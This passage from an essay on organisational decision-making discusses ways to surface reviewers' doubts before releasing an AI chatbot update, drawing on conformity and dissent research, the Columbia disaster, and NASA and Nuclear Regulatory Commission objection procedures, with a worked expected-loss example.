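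In a secret poll, every reviewer gives a view before learning what the others think. This protects people who are afraid to stand out and stops early approvals from influencing later ones. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of several lines matched another in length, after they had heard a group give the same wrong answer. They went along with the group much less often when they could write their answers down privately. Judging lines is much easier than judging a chatbot, but the experiments show that privacy can change what people report.

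A poll can also reveal disagreement within a group. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, interviewed in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, says a majority's power lies in its unanimity. One challenge can free others to speak, even if the challenger is wrong.

The company should show the head of product the individual answers, not just their average. Suppose nine reviewers put the chance of a serious fault at 2%, and the tester who has spent a week talking to the model puts it at 30%. The average is 4.8%, just under the 5% at which the company in the earlier example should hold back an update.

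Anonymity is harder to protect when only a few people did a particular kind of testing. If only two people tested the model by talking to it, a comment about its conversation must have come from one of them. A person outside the launch team could collect the answers and pass on the numbers without names, but a curious manager might still guess who gave which answer.

An anonymous warning may also carry less weight. In the research on why managers ignore bad news, decision-makers took a report more seriously when its author was credible and had the job of reporting. An anonymous reviewer loses both advantages. The person running the poll can partly restore them by confirming that the doubt came from a reviewer with direct experience of the model, and by passing questions back to her.

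### The trial of manager conversations

Another way to reduce fear is to change how managers treat their staff from week to week. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) reports a randomised trial of this approach at Sandoz, then the generic-drugs division of Novartis. *Managing Culture* (Fernández Castro, 2025) gives a later version of the results.

The researchers randomly assigned 684 teams to three groups. Managers in two groups received emails encouraging regular one-to-one meetings, with a page of advice attached. One version told them to ask about each person's needs and aspirations, for instance by inviting staff to bring a topic that mattered to them. The other told them to discuss obstacles to getting work done. Managers in the control group heard only that a study of meeting habits was under way.

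After six weeks, the researchers compared survey answers from the 544 teams (4,349 employees) that had completed both rounds. They measured psychological safety within the team by asking people how much they agreed, from 0 to 100, that they felt safe sharing feedback with colleagues and that the team valued different perspectives.

| Advice to managers | Change in felt safety within the team | Change in feeling free to speak one's mind in the firm |
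|---|---|---|
| Ask about personal needs | +1.7 points | +0.1 |
| Ask about obstacles to work | +0.8 (could be chance) | −1.2 (could be chance) |

The gain of 1.7 points is about 2% of the starting level, or 14% of a standard deviation. In a team of nine, it is equivalent to one person raising her answers by 15 points while the others' stay the same. This is a small effect, but the intervention was only a few emails, which managers were free to ignore. In the 2022 analysis, the third of teams that had felt least safe gained 4.4 points. The third that had felt safest did not gain, but they already scored above 90 and had little room to improve.

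The last column of the table is more relevant to a release. It measures whether people felt free to speak their minds "without fear of negative consequences" in the organisation as a whole. That is closer to a launch meeting, where a tester faces managers from outside her own team. However, the estimate is imprecise and is compatible with anything from a gain of nearly 2 points to a slightly smaller loss.

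Managers told to ask about personal needs also held more one-to-one meetings with their staff. But the researchers did not count objections, so the trial does not show whether people spoke up more, and the final survey came too soon to show whether the improvement lasted. Castro and colleagues describe their trial as the first in a real organisation to test what causes psychological safety, so companies have little other randomised evidence for methods of this kind.

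### A named reviewer for each risk

When many people could object, each may leave it to the others. A common remedy is to make one person responsible for each risk. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that AI developers keep a register, open to all employees, that lists every known risk, its owner, its level before and after safeguards, and what the company plans to do about it. The proposal draws on practice in other industries, but Campos and colleagues do not test whether it makes anyone speak up.

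In their scheme, the owner is a senior manager who decides how to treat the risk. Other people must advise and challenge her, because decision-makers face deadlines and performance targets. An owner who has spent months reducing a risk may also be reluctant to write that she has failed. The reviewer required to give a written view should therefore not be the manager who has to fix the problem.

Making one reviewer responsible for reporting faults does not automatically make an objection more likely. In the earlier version of the volunteer's dilemma, each of ten reviewers had a 30% chance of noticing a fault, and the chance that nobody objected was 21%. If one of them is made responsible and always reports what she notices, her colleagues, knowing this, report less of what they notice. This roughly offsets her reliability, and the chance that nobody objects becomes 22%.

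The chance of silence falls to 5% if the company gives the named reviewer enough time and expertise to notice 95% of faults. It falls further, to about 3%, if all ten reviewers must write down what they noticed and do so honestly. A company would therefore do well to require a written view from every reviewer and to make the named reviewer responsible for collecting and pursuing those views. Reviewers who must answer cannot wait for somebody else to speak up, although a frightened reviewer can still write "no concerns".

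### Premortems

A *premortem* is a meeting held before a decision, in which participants imagine that the project has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method. Participants first write down their reasons alone, then take turns reading them out. Because everyone has been asked to find faults, a tester who names a weakness is cooperating rather than holding things up.

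In a 1989 paper, *Back to the Future*, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events set in the past or the future, some described as certain and others as merely possible. People produced more reasons when the outcome was certain. Moving the event from the future to the past made little difference by itself. Advocates often say that this kind of imagined hindsight makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, and they cite this paper, but it does not show that.

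Mitchell and colleagues did not test whether the reasons participants gave were correct. The participants were not reviewing a product and had no doubts to hide from a boss. The paper supports the narrow advice to ask "The launch failed; why?" rather than "Could the launch fail?"

A later experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins resembled a release review more closely. People who held a premortem on a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it than people who criticised the plan in other ways. Lower confidence is useful if a team is too optimistic, but a mistake if the plan is sound.

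### Devil's advocates and people who disagree

A *devil's advocate* is someone assigned to argue against a proposal. Nemeth's experiments suggest that this method loses much of the benefit of sincere dissent, although it seems to spare people the personal risk.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment comparing sincere dissent with devil's advocacy. Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that seemed to come from other people but had been written by the researchers. Two of these people agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In some groups, a third argued for high compensation, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were identical in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts, which the researchers sorted into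 the participants' own ideas and paraphrases of others' arguments.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that in their earlier comparison, the devil's advocate mainly led people to find more support for what they already thought. In the 2001 experiment, they measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. A real dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate they tested: one whose own opinion nobody knew, one known to believe what she was arguing, and one known not to.

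The result for the advocate who believed her own argument suggests that formally appointing a tester as devil's advocate may make her objection less effective, even if the manager knows she has real doubts. Colleagues can treat the objection as part of her role. Nemeth thinks that a sincere opponent stimulates thought, but that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

Assigned dissent can still have some value. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate and others used dialectical inquiry, in which people typically develop a rival plan from opposite assumptions. The devil's advocate groups produced better assumptions but took longer. The study compared two kinds of formal dissent, so it does not show how much either improves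 on ordinary discussion.

A company should look for a reviewer who has real doubts before appointing a devil's advocate. If no reviewer has any, a devil's advocate may be better than nothing.

### The loss of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had caused. Over the following days they tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, which the Defense Department might have been able to take.

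The requests for pictures went through different managers and outside the official procedure. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked colleagues who needed the pictures and found nobody with a mandatory requirement for them. She did not reach the engineers who were assessing the damage, and on 22 January she stopped the request that the Defense Department had begun to act on. The engineers could not prove that they needed the pictures without knowing what the pictures would show.

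Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the assessment, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but did not send it to the managers, because he did not want to bypass his superiors. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth. The shuttle broke up, killing all seven people aboard.

Ham had some reason for her decision, since she believed little could be done about a damaged wing during the flight. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later asked NASA to study whether a second shuttle could have rescued the crew, and NASA judged that a rescue would have been very challenging but feasible if managers had recognised the damage early enough.

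The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that organisational barriers had "stifled professional differences of opinion". Safety staff had attended the mission meetings but did not press the engineers' concerns. Engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, as they had before Challenger's last launch.

After Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA's reforms included a new safety office at its headquarters and a confidential reporting system. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia in 2003 found that safety staff still depended for much of their funding on the programmes they were supposed to check, although the 87 flights between the two accidents must have looked like good evidence that the reforms worked. The reporting system was also designed for hazards that can wait, so it was of little use to engineers who had two weeks to raise their concerns before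 Columbia re-entered the atmosphere.

### NASA's dissent process

The board recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA set one up and later reorganised it, so that senior specialists in engineering, safety and health now have their own line of authority alongside project managers.

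NASA's written rules also let someone who disagrees with a decision agree after all, support the decision while still disagreeing, or ask a higher level of management to review it. In a formal dissent, the two sides jointly write a document listing the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and what each recommends. The document goes to the next level of management, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the head of NASA.

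The joint document addresses several of the problems with the Columbia requests. A manager who reads it knows who is objecting and why, and both sides have had to separate facts from judgements. Rocha would also have had a recognised way to go over his superiors' heads, though he would still have had to decide to use it.

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off the fuel tank. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and decided to launch. The two men recorded their objection but did not appeal, because they thought the danger was mainly to the vehicle, since the crew of a damaged shuttle could stay on the space station until they were rescued.

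Griffin knew which objections he was overruling, unlike the officials who approved Challenger's last launch. Discovery returned safely that July, but this doesn't show that he was right, since risky flights usually succeed.

NASA lost two shuttles and their crews in the 113 flights up to and including Columbia's last, and none in the 22 flights that followed. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been (111/113)²², or about 68%. The record is therefore too short to show whether the new process made flights safer.

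### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles objections

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has separate procedures for objecting before and after a decision.

*Non-concurrence* applies to a document that the agency has not yet issued, such as a licence decision or an inspection report.

1. An employee who has worked on the document, or whose approval it needs, decides that she cannot agree with it. The agency encourages her to discuss this informally first.
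2. She writes her reasons on a form.
3. Her supervisor comments, and the manager responsible for the document explains what he has changed or why he has changed nothing.
4. The official who signs the document considers the objection before issuing it, and the completed form stays with the file.

An employee who refuses to sign the document cannot veto it. But her refusal can no longer be mistaken for a missing signature, and the official cannot properly issue the document without an answer to her objection. This procedure would suit a release gate well because it takes effect before the product is released.

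A *differing professional opinion* challenges a decision or position that the agency has already adopted.

1. The employee describes the position, why she thinks it is wrong and what could happen if the agency keeps it.
2. The agency checks that the matter qualifies for the procedure.
3. A senior manager appoints a small panel of people who were not involved. The employee can suggest names for one of the places.
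4. The panel agrees with her on what the dispute is about, investigates it and writes a report.
5. The senior manager decides, and she may appeal to a higher official.

Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used both procedures. He argued that the discovery of a new fault nearby had put the plant outside the earthquake limits in its licence. His non-concurrence in 2012 did not change the agency's position, so he submitted a differing professional opinion in July 2013, but the panel disagreed with him. The plant kept running throughout the process, which ended when the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014.

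Peck received a reasoned answer, which many objectors never get, but it took 14 months. A company that releases a new model every few weeks could not wait that long. Some objections are wrong, so a rejected opinion does not by itself show that a procedure has failed. Judging the procedures would require knowing how many serious doubts were never raised through them.

Employees can also fear reprisals even when they have a formal right to object. An internal study published by the commission in 2018 found that some employees feared reprisals for raising concerns or believed they had suffered them. An employee who uses either procedure normally has to identify herself to the managers who will affect her career. The procedures give her a way to object and get an answer, but her colleagues will judge the risk of using them by what they think happened to the last person who did.

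### Unused channels, rituals and false alarms

A company with a dissent channel may take a lack of objections as good news. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, give a formula for how much can be inferred from a period without new problems. If *T* cases in a row reveal no new kind of problem, one can be 95% confident that the chance of finding one in the next case is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/T). After 50 releases with no new kind of problem, this upper limit is about 6%.

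The formula assumes that people report what they find. If they report only one new problem in five, the same 50 releases with no reported new problems are compatible with new problems in as many as 29% of releases. Li and Zhao use the term "silence-induced false stability" for a record that stops changing because people have stopped contributing to it.

Li and Zhao argue that good records can cause silence. Colleagues may tell each other frankly about a mistake over lunch, but hold back if the company will store the story permanently under their names. Li and Zhao present no data on this, so the effect is a plausible prediction, not a finding. Still, the prediction conflicts with the usual advice to record each objection in the objector's own words. One compromise is to keep the original statement where only a few people can read it, circulate a version without names, and forbid managers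 to use either in performance reviews.

Inviting dissent can also become a ritual. If a team holds a premortem before every launch but never changes a plan as a result, people will learn to offer harmless reasons for failure. A company could check for this by recording what each premortem changed, and could stop holding them if they never change anything.

Methods that draw out doubts will draw out mistaken ones too. Suppose each of ten reviewers has a 10% chance of doubting a sound update. If their doubts are independent, at least one reviewer will doubt about 65% of sound updates. A rule that any doubt delays the release would then delay most sound updates, and managers would probably start discouraging doubts. Checking each doubt quickly, as in the earlier example of the nervous tester, would keep the delays short.

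### The ten-reviewer release again

The invented chatbot company could combine these methods without adding an eleventh reviewer. The table sets out what each step rests on.

| Step | Direct evidence | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Managers hold regular one-to-one meetings about what staff need | A randomised trial found a small rise in felt safety within teams | That reviewers will then object to more releases |
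| Reviewers answer a secret poll before they see any sign-offs | Experiments found less conformity when people answered privately | That this works for a vague doubt about a product |
| Everyone writes a view, and a named reviewer pursues the doubts about each risk | None | That people will answer honestly and the named reviewer will have time to look |
| If nobody reports a doubt, the team holds a short premortem | People give more reasons for an outcome they are told is certain | That the reasons are correct and the head of product will act on them |
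| Any serious doubt leads to a quick check | None | That the check is cheap and finds real faults |
| The head of product answers in writing, and the objector can appeal | NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission use such procedures, but without a controlled test | That the answer improves his decision |

The company asks each reviewer to estimate the chance of a serious fault and explain the estimate in one sentence. The tester writes 30% and "It behaves oddly when I disagree with it." She still has no measurement, but she no longer has to decide whether her doubt deserves a meeting. The safety specialist, who is responsible for unexplained behaviour, asks to see the conversations that worried her.

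By now the company has announced the launch. As before, a delay would lose 10 units and a faulty release would lose 20. If the head of product releases the update, the expected loss is 0.3 × 20, or 6 units. This is less than the loss from a delay, so the tester's 30% estimate does not justify one.

He can also ask the second tester to spend a day repeating the conversations, which counts as a loss of 1 unit. If this check reliably reveals any fault, and he delays only when it finds one, the expected loss falls to 1 + 0.3 × 10, or 4 units. Even a check that catches half of all faults lowers it to 5.5, so her doubt justifies a day's work even though it is too weak to justify a delay.

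If the second tester finds nothing, the head of product writes down why he is releasing the update and what would make him stop the rollout at 1% of users. The first tester can accept his decision, or the two of them can send the chief executive a joint page with the facts they agree on and the point they still dispute.
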